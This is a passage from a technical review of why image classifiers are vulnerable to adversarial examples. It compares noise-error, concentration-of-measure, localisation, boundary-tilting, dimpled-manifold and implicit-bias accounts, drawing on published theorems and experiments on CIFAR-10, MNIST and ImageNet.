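If adversarial errors and noise errors have the same cause, a method that really reduces one should usually reduce the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to test images at five levels of severity. These are some of the CIFAR-10 accuracies, averaged over the five levels. The overall figure leaves out Gaussian noise because one of the networks had trained on it.

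| Training | Overall | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training helped a lot with shot noise, a random grain that is stronger in bright areas, although the network had never trained on random noise. The network did worse on fog and contrast, so the link doesn't extend to every corruption. The formula doesn't predict that it would, because fog changes the whole picture systematically, which independent noise almost never does. For the same reason, the formula doesn't account for errors under translation.

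Accuracy on noisy images can depend on small details. The ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57% of images correctly under the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise. Saving the same kind of noisy image as a JPEG file, a change people can hardly see, lowered accuracy to 10%.

The authors also measured several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences compress the picture, remove noise from it, or resize it at random before classification. They had seemed to work because they deprived attackers of useful gradients, as did the very large logits described earlier. None of them improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend noise as an easy check on any new defence, because one that pushes the boundary away from the images should also make fewer noise errors.

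This check can reject a defence that works. An MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues resists small l-infinity perturbations, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. The robust network appears to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, turning dark greys black and light greys white. Small changes to a nearly black or nearly white pixel then have no effect, while noise pushes some pixels past the threshold. The boundary of such a network is far from flat. Thresholding suits MNIST because most of its pixels are close to black or white, unlike those in colour photographs.

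### Why much larger random perturbations often fail

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, reported results that seem to count against this view. They split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes and trained a small convolutional network on each pair. For each test image, they moved along the gradient of the loss until the network's label changed. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times as large as that attack.

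In the median class pair, the gradient attack succeeded on 90% of the test images that the network had classified correctly. Random perturbations twice as long as the attack changed the label of only 0.17% of these vulnerable images, even though an image counted if just one of its 2,000 perturbations worked. The share was 2.6% at five times the attack's length and 41% at ten times. At ten times the length, it was only 2.5% for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG19, two standard ImageNet networks.

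A flat boundary predicts that random perturbations will mostly fail at these lengths. A random perturbation of length L typically moves the image only L/√n towards the boundary. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation ten times as long as the distance to the boundary covers about 18% of that distance. To cross, it would have to point towards the boundary by 5.5 times the typical amount, which happens less than once in 50 million draws. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it would take about 39 times the typical amount. Sutton and colleagues prove a version of this themselves. If a flat boundary lies at distance D, the chance that a random point within a distance L of the image falls beyond it is at most

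½(1 − D²/L²)^(n/2)

Random perturbations on CIFAR-10 caused errors surprisingly often. The most likely reason is that the attack's length overstates the distance to the boundary, because the attack only searched along one direction, the gradient at the clean image. Two of the published examples can be used to estimate by how much. For a cat picture, the attack had length 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 random perturbations of length 19.41 caused an error. That length corresponds to a σ of 0.35, so the flat-boundary formula puts the nearest error at about 0.61, a third of the attack's length. For an aeroplane picture, the attack had length 0.39, and 4 of 2,000 random perturbations of length 3.92 caused an error, which gives a distance of about 0.20. A stronger attack on the same two pictures could test these predictions. If it found no closer errors, the boundary there would have to be curved or surround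 the image on several sides.

The results of Sutton and colleagues don't contradict the second view, because the two papers hold different quantities fixed as the number of pixels, n, grows. Ford and colleagues fix σ, so the noise gets longer in proportion to √n and the error rate at a given distance from the boundary stays the same. Sutton and colleagues fix the length of the perturbation, so σ shrinks like 1/√n and the error rate falls towards zero.

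Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which random perturbations of fixed length still cause errors in high dimensions. They draw the images of each class from one half of a ball, and the decision boundary is the flat face where the halves meet. As the dimension n grows, the distance from a typical image to that face shrinks like 1/√n. Since σ shrinks at the same rate, the error rate approaches a constant. If a fixed gap separates the halves, random errors disappear as the dimension grows, but an attacker can still cross the gap. They conclude that the gap prevents random testing from revealing the vulnerability.

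Errors on noisy inputs are good evidence of adversarial errors nearby, but passing a noise test is only weak evidence of safety. If a network classifies 2,000 noisy copies of an input correctly, its error rate is probably below about 0.15%, so a flat boundary would be at least 3σ away. At σ = 0.1, that is a distance of only 0.3. Defences that classify many noisy copies and take a vote face a related problem, discussed with noise training below.

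### Why networks make errors in noise at all

The formula relates two measurements but, like the √n ratio in the first view, doesn't explain why the boundary is so close to so many images. A boundary close to the image causes both noise errors and adversarial errors, so it would be equally fair to call test error in noise a natural consequence of adversarial examples.

A flat boundary can be far from the data, as it is for Tanay and Griffin's black and white half-images. Something about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, or about how networks learn from them, must therefore place the boundary close to the images.

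Part of the problem is that networks generalise poorly in noise. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. Ford and colleagues don't find this very surprising, since networks also misclassify some clean test images, but those are a small minority, while errors in noise are widespread. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate in noise of at least one in a thousand. By the flat-boundary formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31, even though the network was trained on the same kind of noise.

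## Third view: high-dimensional data make nearby errors unavoidable

According to the third view, the decision boundary runs close to most images because the space they occupy has thousands of dimensions. If images fill such a space evenly enough, any set that holds even 1% of them lies close to nearly all the others. This applies to the set of images a classifier gets wrong, so training and architecture would affect the distance to the nearest error only by changing the error rate. The mathematics is undisputed, but it assumes that images fill the space evenly enough, and photographs don't appear to.

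### Why a small set lies close to almost every point

If we pick a random point on the surface of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. When d is large, each coordinate is very nearly Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever point we call the pole.

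Suppose a classifier errs on a cap around the pole that covers 1% of the surface. The edge of the cap is 2.33 standard deviations, or 2.33/√d, above the equator, by the same Gaussian figure as in the second view. The median point lies on the equator, so it is about that far from an error. This distance is 0.10 for d = 500 and 0.04 for the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart in both cases.

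By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, no error set of the same area lies farther from the remaining points than a cap does. So 2.33/√d is an upper limit on the median distance for every classifier that errs on 1% of the sphere, whatever the shape of its boundary. This is an example of concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that isn't tiny. The second view applied a Gaussian version of it to the noisy copies of one image. Here it applies to the data themselves, so the limit holds for clean inputs.

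### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task for which they knew the data distribution exactly. Half of the points come from a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and half from a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. A network has to tell which sphere a point belongs to. Comparing a point's distance from the centre with any threshold between 1 and 1.3 classifies every point correctly.

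Their first network had two hidden layers of ReLUs, trained on 50 million random points and made no errors on 20 million new ones. The experimenters then searched for errors with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the correct label never changes. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In one flat slice through the centre, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

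These errors were even closer than they had to be. If the errors filled a cap covering one ten-millionth of the sphere, the average point would be 0.23 from the nearest error.

A simpler network shows how such rare errors can arise. Its one hidden layer squares its inputs, and after a rotation of the axes its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here z is the rotated point. The network is perfect exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 α's were in this range. After training on one million, at least 325 were outside it, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. On a random point of the inner sphere, the sum is close to the average of the α's, so values that are too large offset values that are too small. An attacker can move the point along the sphere towards the axes where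 α is outside the range to cause an error.

Training does little to prevent this, because it minimises the average loss. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and trained it further, the average loss on new points fell, but adversarial errors appeared within 1,000 steps.

Their theorem extends the cap calculation to any error rate. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. To see how close networks come to this limit, they trained 60, using four random starts for each combination of three architectures and five training set sizes. They measured each network several times during training, using a million random points to estimate the error rate and PGD from 100 points to estimate the distance.

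The distances were close to the limit for all three architectures, including an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters. A few were slightly above it because both measurements are noisy. The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, whose error rates were too low to estimate from a million points.

On this task, a network can move its errors farther from the data only by making fewer of them. Even lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the limit only from 0.10 to 0.21. But a network can avoid these errors, as the squaring network did with enough data.

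### Theorems about every classifier

Other theorems extend the argument beyond spheres. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) also start with a classifier that makes some errors. They prove that if the data distribution is concentrated, most inputs lie close to one the classifier gets wrong, and the change needed per pixel to reach it shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Images with independent, uniformly random pixel values satisfy this assumption. According to *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), an attacker can also find these nearby errors with a feasible amount of computation when the data's coordinates are independent.

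Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, cover classifiers that make no errors at all, because they count any nearby input with a different predicted label as an adversarial example. They assume a limit U on the density of each class, meaning its probability per unit of volume. All possible images together form a cube of volume 1, so a class spread evenly over the cube has U = 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The share of its images that the classifier gets wrong, or that have another label within an l2 distance of ε, is at least

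1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a misprint in the exponent of the original statement. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is at least 99.3% however many pixels the images have. For comparison, two random images of CIFAR-10 size are about 23 apart.

The guarantee depends strongly on U. If every pixel value in a class of CIFAR-10-sized images is in the lower half of its range, the images lie within a fraction 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The guaranteed share is then negative, and therefore uninformative, until ε reaches about 26.

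*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the density limit with the assumption that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into an image. Such lists are concentrated, so a short move from most of them reaches one whose image gets a different label. Because the generator is smooth, the image also changes little. This bounds the robustness of every classifier on such data, though the bound is weak if the generator magnifies small moves. The paper also proves that some perturbations transfer between accurate classifiers.

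*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives a minimum error rate under attack from the distances between two equally common classes. Suppose we can pair a share q of the images in one class with different images in the other, so that the attacker can turn either image in a pair into the other. Every classifier then errs on at least q/2 of all images under attack, because it errs on at least one image in each pair. If it labels the second image correctly, the attacker can cause an error on the first by turning it into the second, and if it labels the second wrongly, that is already an error.

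### Do photographs fill the space evenly?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for an MNIST counterpart to their theorem and found that a strong one can't exist. They placed a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, with 1% of the digits beyond it. If a classifier got exactly those digits wrong, the average distance to an error would be 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated distance of 5.0.

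The sphere varies equally in all directions, but most of the variation in MNIST lies in about 100 of its 784 dimensions. A classifier's errors on MNIST can therefore lie far from most of the data, at the extreme of a direction in which the data vary widely. The ordinary network's sensitivity must have a cause other than its error rate.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated the concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2019. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues credit such work with connecting the theory to real data, but point out that it covers only small images and can't show how concentration changes with resolution.

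Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, identified a property that data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They call this property "concentration", but it is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localisation. A class is localised if nearly all its images lie in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions n grows.

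Pal and colleagues prove that if some classifier errs on at most a share δ of images under perturbations up to l2 size ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its images in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. Such localisation does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. A second theorem therefore also requires the classes to be separated. If each class has all but a share δ of its images in its own set, and at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier errs on at most a share δ + γ of images under the same perturbations.

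Their example uses a single sphere of radius 1. One class occupies a cap around the pole, and its points are equally likely to lie at any distance from the pole up to 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at the edge of the cap separates the two. With perturbations of up to 0.01, an attacker can push only a tenth of the first class across the boundary, and almost none of the second in high dimensions. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't apply because the first class's density grows without limit toward the pole.

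Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in real image datasets are separated. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class of the nearest image withstands every perturbation shorter than r. Yang and colleagues conclude that a function whose output changes slowly around the images can be both accurate and robust on these datasets.

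However, separation between sampled images is weak evidence about unsampled ones. If two classes are the two hemispheres of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, ten thousand random points will all be more than 1 apart, but half of all points on the sphere lie within 0.03 of the equator, where the class changes. A classifier that is robust on the sampled points could still fail on most new ones.

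Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation directly in three image collections: vegetable seeds, food and the output of ten AI image generators. For each class, they calculated the volume of the smallest box that contained all its images, with the box's axes aligned to the directions in which the class varies. For the seeds, the geometric mean of the box's sides was about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96. Even with sides of 0.45, the volume is only about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. For a volume that small, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee unless a typical pixel value changes by at least half of its full range.

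The finding that photographs take up very little volume is well supported, but the measured trend is less so. The 96 by 96 pictures have 27,648 values each, and the researchers had to create flipped, cropped and filtered copies to reach about 30,000 images per class. With so few images per dimension, a box comes out too thin in some directions. The average side of the box around the whole seed collection also shrank from 0.65 to 0.10, so most of the narrowing is common to all the classes and doesn't show that they are separated.

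### Larger images and sharper images

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical copies. If each block measures b by b pixels, a classifier can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the original digits. A perturbation must then be b times as long to change the label, so the change per pixel stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution, not dimension, is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. The CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues became more vulnerable when their images were larger. That increase therefore came from the networks, not from a limit on all classifiers.

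Copying pixels adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (June 2026) instead shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, which gave them the same scenes at four levels of detail. For each collection and resolution, they trained four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions. Each architecture had four versions, with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input or noise removal, making 192 networks in all.

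They attacked every network with gradient steps until the label changed, tuning the attack to keep the perturbation small. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to change the label on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives their figures for the most robust network at each resolution, converted to a typical change per pixel value and an l2 size.

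| Pictures | Change per value, 64 pixels per side | Change per value, 400 pixels per side | l2 size, 64 | l2 size, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change needed per pixel value fell in all three collections, and the authors conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension increases. But the total length of the perturbation grew, by factors between 1.3 and 2.6. It would have grown by a factor of 6.25 if tolerance per pixel had stayed constant, and hardly at all on an evenly filled cube. The growth of gradients described under the first view would also keep the length roughly constant, so these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

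They also measured attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. Averaged over the possible labels, these needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an attack that could aim for any wrong label, or 1.5 to 2 times the length. This ratio fell as resolution increased for the seeds and the food, but not for the AI-generated pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the extra change needed vanishes in high dimensions, under the same limit on density and if every class region also keeps a fixed share of the cube.

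They leave open whether geometry, real data or the networks cause the trend. As with the enlarged digits, a classifier could average a sharp picture down to 64 by 64 pixels and then apply the best classifier for that size. Averaging never increases the typical change per pixel, so this classifier would tolerate at least as large a change per pixel as the 64-by-64 classifier does, although it might be less accurate on clean pictures. High dimension therefore doesn't make the decline in the table unavoidable. More probably, the networks learned to use fine detail that small changes can disturb.

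### The argument from human vision

People recognise photographs despite perturbations too small to notice, and Pal and colleagues present human vision as an existing robust classifier. Researchers choose limits such as 8/255 partly because people hardly see the change, so people are robust at those sizes almost by definition. Human vision is still a fair counterexample, because the strongest theorems cover every possible way of labelling images, including a person's. If photographs met the theorems' assumptions at imperceptible perturbation sizes, such perturbations would fool people too.

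Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, seem to contradict this with a theorem that needs no assumption about the data and applies to people. For any class that contains at most half of all possible 224 by 224 colour images, changing about 634 of an image's 150,528 values is enough to change the label of more than 99% of the images in the class. They imagine a person who labels every picture that means something and leaves static unlabelled. The theorem implies that a small change can erase the meaning of most of the labelled pictures. Their example of a small change is a line drawing of a parachute added to random static. The drawing changes few pixels and is easy to see.

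The theorem weights every possible combination of pixel values equally, and photographs are a tiny fraction of those combinations, so it could hold even if people were robust on every photograph. The changes it allows are also small only in how many values they affect, because each of the 634 values can move across its full range.

The robustness of human vision doesn't prove that a network could learn the same from 50,000 labelled pictures. No one has been able to run a gradient-based attack on a person, and Dai and Gifford cite experiments in which adversarial images did influence people's answers. A counterexample to the claim that nearby errors are unavoidable, and one that doesn't depend on people, is the mathematically verified MNIST network that Croce and Hein reported. It classifies real images robustly, though very simple ones. Pal and colleagues note that certified defences also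 give some guarantees on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Which theorems bear on photographs

The theorems for evenly filled spheres and cubes, for independent pixel values and for classes of modest density concern idealised data. The result of Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody would apply to photographs if someone showed that they are concentrated, but MNIST isn't concentrated enough to explain the errors of ordinary networks. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues covers a smooth generator's pictures and extends to photographs only as far as the generator reproduces their distribution. Dohmatob's limit applies to photographs directly, but it is zero when the classes are too far apart for the attacker's changes to make them overlap. Human vision suggests that this is true of most photographs when the changes are imperceptible.

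Robust classifiers for photographs therefore very probably exist, and the harder problem is explaining why training doesn't find them. Yang and colleagues attribute this to current training methods, which either let the output change too quickly around the images or generalise too poorly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also says the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

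## Fourth view: training leaves directions unconstrained where the data do not vary

According to the fourth view, ordinary training fails to find robust classifiers because photographs vary along only a few directions. The training images hardly constrain the classifier along all the other directions, so its decision boundary can lie very close to every image without causing any training errors.

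Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi counted these directions in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023). They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a dataset varies most, and found that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variance. This count assumes that the data manifold is flat. Salvatore and colleagues allowed for curvature by using distances between neighbouring images, and estimated only about 20 dimensions for a single class of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet photographs.

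### A perfect boundary that is close to every point

Suppose an input has two values, x₁ and x₂. All points of one class are at (1, 0) and all points of the other are at (−1, 0), so x₂ is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ has a vertical boundary, x₁ = 0, which is a distance of 1 from every data point.

Now take a classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 20x₂. It gives every data point exactly the same score as before, so its training loss is the same. But its boundary is much closer:

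distance from (1, 0) to the boundary = 1 / √(1² + 20²) ≈ 0.05

The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary from (1, 0) is about (−0.0025, −0.05). It is almost entirely along x₂, which is unrelated to the class.

The argument still holds if x₂ varies a little. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.01, then 20x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.2. The tilted classifier then misclassifies a point only when x₂ is more than five standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, which happens about once in 3.5 million points.

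### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin call this mechanism boundary tilting. They measure the tilt relative to the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its flat boundary lies halfway between the two averages and is the upright line in the example above. The boundary x₁ + 20x₂ = 0 is tilted about 87 degrees from that line. Tilting the upright boundary about the midpoint between the averages by an angle θ multiplies its distance from them by cos θ.

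Tilting the boundary towards a direction of low variance reduces accuracy very little. For Gaussian data with a variance of 1 along one direction and one millionth along another, Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of points. A typical point ends up about six times closer to the boundary.

They attribute the tilt in trained classifiers to overfitting under weak regularisation, where the penalty on large weights is too small. To show this, they replaced 5% of their black and white half-images with pure static. No classifier can do better than guess on static, so the lowest possible error rate on new images is 2.5%. A well-regularised support vector machine tilted its boundary by only 3 degrees. Without regularisation, it tilted the boundary by 87 degrees and classified every training image correctly, including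 the static. The perturbations that fooled this unregularised classifier were barely visible and resembled the ones that fool GoogLeNet, even though the classifier is linear.

The same thing happened with handwritten 3s and 7s. As regularisation weakened over seven levels, the tilt grew from 4 to 83 degrees, and the error rate on test digits was lowest at an intermediate level. The most tilted boundaries relied heavily on directions of low variance, but not on directions with no variance, because there is nothing to overfit along them.

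Regularisation stopped helping when Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data before training. After they equalised the variance of the pixels, the error rate on test digits was 1.2%, but the tilt was about 86 degrees. After they equalised the variance of the principal directions, the error rate was 1.5%, and a perturbation of l2 size around 10⁻¹⁸ could change the label. In both cases, the rescaling magnified directions in which the digits hardly vary.

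They suggested that deep networks overfit through a nonlinear version of tilting, but they didn't know how to regularise such networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training regularises them by removing the tilt along low-variance directions. In its experiments, training against stronger attacks brought the network's adversarial examples closer to the data manifold.

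### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a nonlinear account for two-class classifiers. They compare the decision boundary to a thin metal sheet that training hammers into shape. Before training, the sheet may pass well above the data manifold in some region, so that all the images there get the same label. Training pushes the sheet down where that label is wrong, or up if the sheet started below the manifold. Most pushes therefore bring the sheet closer to the manifold, and in what the paper calls the clinging phase, it comes to lie close to the manifold everywhere within a few passes through the training data. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, the sheet bends slightly to pass below the images of one class and above those of the other.

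The decision boundary could instead be an upright wall between the classes, far from most images. Shamir and colleagues argue that training tends to produce the dimpled sheet because the sheet needs less bending than the wall. If the score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, even a shallow dimple gives an image a confident score. That steepness also lets a tiny perpendicular perturbation change the label.

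The model predicts that adversarial perturbations look like noise, because they point away from all natural images, including those of the target class. Adversarial training should deepen the dimples. The shortest way across the boundary then has a larger component along the manifold, so perturbations that fool a robust network should look more like the target class, as earlier experiments had found. Noise training should also deepen the dimples, since random noise is mostly perpendicular to a thin manifold. In another experiment, a network trained only on adversarial images, labeled with the wrong classes the original network had assigned them, classified many ordinary images correctly. The model offers a possible explanation: the attack had moved each image across the old boundary, so fitting a new boundary to the moved images and their new labels would roughly recreate the old one.

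Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network on points along a line in a plane, and another on points from a plane in three-dimensional space, to watch the two phases. In both cases the boundary first moved close to the data and then bent around individual points. They couldn't draw the boundary for CIFAR-10, so they tracked its average distance from the test images while they trained a ResNet50. The distance fell quickly during the first few passes and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but an average distance can't show whether the boundary follows the shape of the manifold. The boundary was already close to the images before training, as expected from the theorems about random networks in the first view.

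The model's main open problem is explaining why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. Shamir and colleagues hope the explanation is that the networks all learn from the same image manifold.

### Why the starting weights survive

Melamed and colleagues proved part of this picture for a two-layer network whose data lie in a flat subspace through the origin. The network has d input values and m hidden ReLUs, and its score is

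N(x) = u₁·ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + uₘ·ReLU(wₘ · x)

Training adjusts the first-layer weights wᵢ, which start as independent Gaussian values with variance 1/d. The output weights uᵢ stay fixed at ±1/√m. The data subspace has d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ directions perpendicular to it.

The weights wᵢ affect the score only through wᵢ · x, and the derivative of wᵢ · x with respect to wᵢ is x. Each training step therefore changes wᵢ by a combination of training images, all of which lie in the subspace. The component of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts. In the two-value example, training would never change a weight on x₂, because x₂ is always 0.

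These leftover weights make the score sensitive to perpendicular perturbations. At any point in the subspace where k hidden units are active, the perpendicular part of the gradient has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in a 216-dimensional subspace and half the units were active, this would be about 0.48. The theorem is meant for images of length about √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10. Training almost stops once every training image has a fairly large score on the correct side of the boundary, so the images with the smallest scores should need a perturbation much shorter than themselves.

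A steep gradient at one point doesn't prove that the label changes nearby. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation that does change it, with a length of at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

Here k′ is the number of active units whose output weights favour the other label. The perturbation adds up the perpendicular components of all the hidden units' weights, with signs chosen to increase the inputs of those k′ units. Its direction is the same for every image in the subspace, up to a change of sign, so it is a universal perturbation. But that direction comes from the random starting weights, so two independently initialized networks would have almost unrelated directions, and the theorem doesn't explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

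This second theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the network can then have at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their proof technique. The bound on the gradient holds without it.

They also proved that two changes to training reduce the perpendicular gradient. One is to start with smaller weights. If their initial standard deviation is 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the perpendicular gradient is at most 1/√d. Changing the classification of a point with a score of about 1 would then take a perpendicular perturbation roughly as long as the image.

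The other remedy is to add a penalty on the squared weights. At each step, the penalty multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the penalty's strength. The data have no effect on these weights, so after T steps they have shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. To bring the perpendicular gradient below 1/√d for 3,072 inputs, this factor has to be about 1/78. With ηλ = 0.0001, that takes about 44,000 steps.

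To test the first remedy, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. When the first layer started with smaller weights, attacks perpendicular to the subspace and unrestricted attacks had to change an image more to cross the decision boundary. The change needed for attacks within the subspace stayed almost the same.

The remedies are less certain to work on photographs, which vary at least slightly in most directions. Fitting those small variations can reduce the training loss, which counteracts a penalty on the weights, as it did in Tanay and Griffin's experiments. Shamir and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier with a weight penalty, and small perturbations still fooled it. It is an open problem whether the theorems extend to curved manifolds.

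### When training prefers a fragile solution

Even when the data vary in every direction, gradient descent can find a fragile network although a robust one would also fit the data. This tendency to reach some solutions rather than others is called implicit bias.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied training points of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A two-layer ReLU network can classify such data robustly by using a separate hidden unit for each training point, active only near that point. Changing a predicted label then takes a perturbation with a length of order √d. They proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps doesn't converge to such a robust network if it fits the data. It approaches a network that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the total squared weights while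 giving every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Small weights with fixed scores mean a distant boundary for a linear classifier, but not for a network with hidden units.

In the network that training approaches, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training points. An attacker can build a perturbation by adding up a small multiple of every training point, with the sign set by the point's label. Each part changes the hidden units' inputs slightly, and the changes add up, much as they do over the pixels in the first view. With N training points and both classes well represented, the perturbation's length is of order √(d/N). If N is about as large as d and the points are almost exactly perpendicular, this length doesn't grow with d. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works on every training point and on networks of any width, and it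 would transfer, unlike the perturbation of Melamed and colleagues.

The theorem applies only to training sets of limited size, but in experiments the same perturbation also changed nearly all labels in much larger sets. A more serious weakness is that the theorem covers only the training points, and a network can count as robust on those by memorising each one separately. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single points with Gaussian clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. It proved that gradient descent then converges to a network that classifies new points well but can be fooled on them by a perturbation much shorter than √d. A different two-layer network would withstand perturbations of order √d. Here too, the same perturbation works across points and networks.

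These results explain fragility differently from boundary tilting. Vardi and colleagues' perturbation is a combination of training points, so it lies within the directions the data occupy. Frei and colleagues' clusters spread in every direction, so no direction is free of data. A low-dimensional manifold is therefore one possible reason why training produces fragile networks, and the implicit bias of gradient descent is another.

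The bias depends on the setting. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that gradient flow learns robust classifiers for Gaussian clusters whose centres are exactly perpendicular and equally far from the origin.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that image classifiers make adversarial errors on the data manifold itself. Unconstrained directions alone would not explain such errors. The two-sphere experiment in the third view had already produced them on artificial data.

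They needed a manifold to search. They knew it exactly for one dataset, because they had made the images by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained a generative network for each class. Its encoder turns an image into a short code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. The attacker changes the code slightly and gives the decoded image to the classifier. Since the decoder was trained on a single class, its output should still belong to that class.

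This attack fooled the classifiers, but it was much harder to carry out than an ordinary attack and usually changed the image more. The changes were also meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

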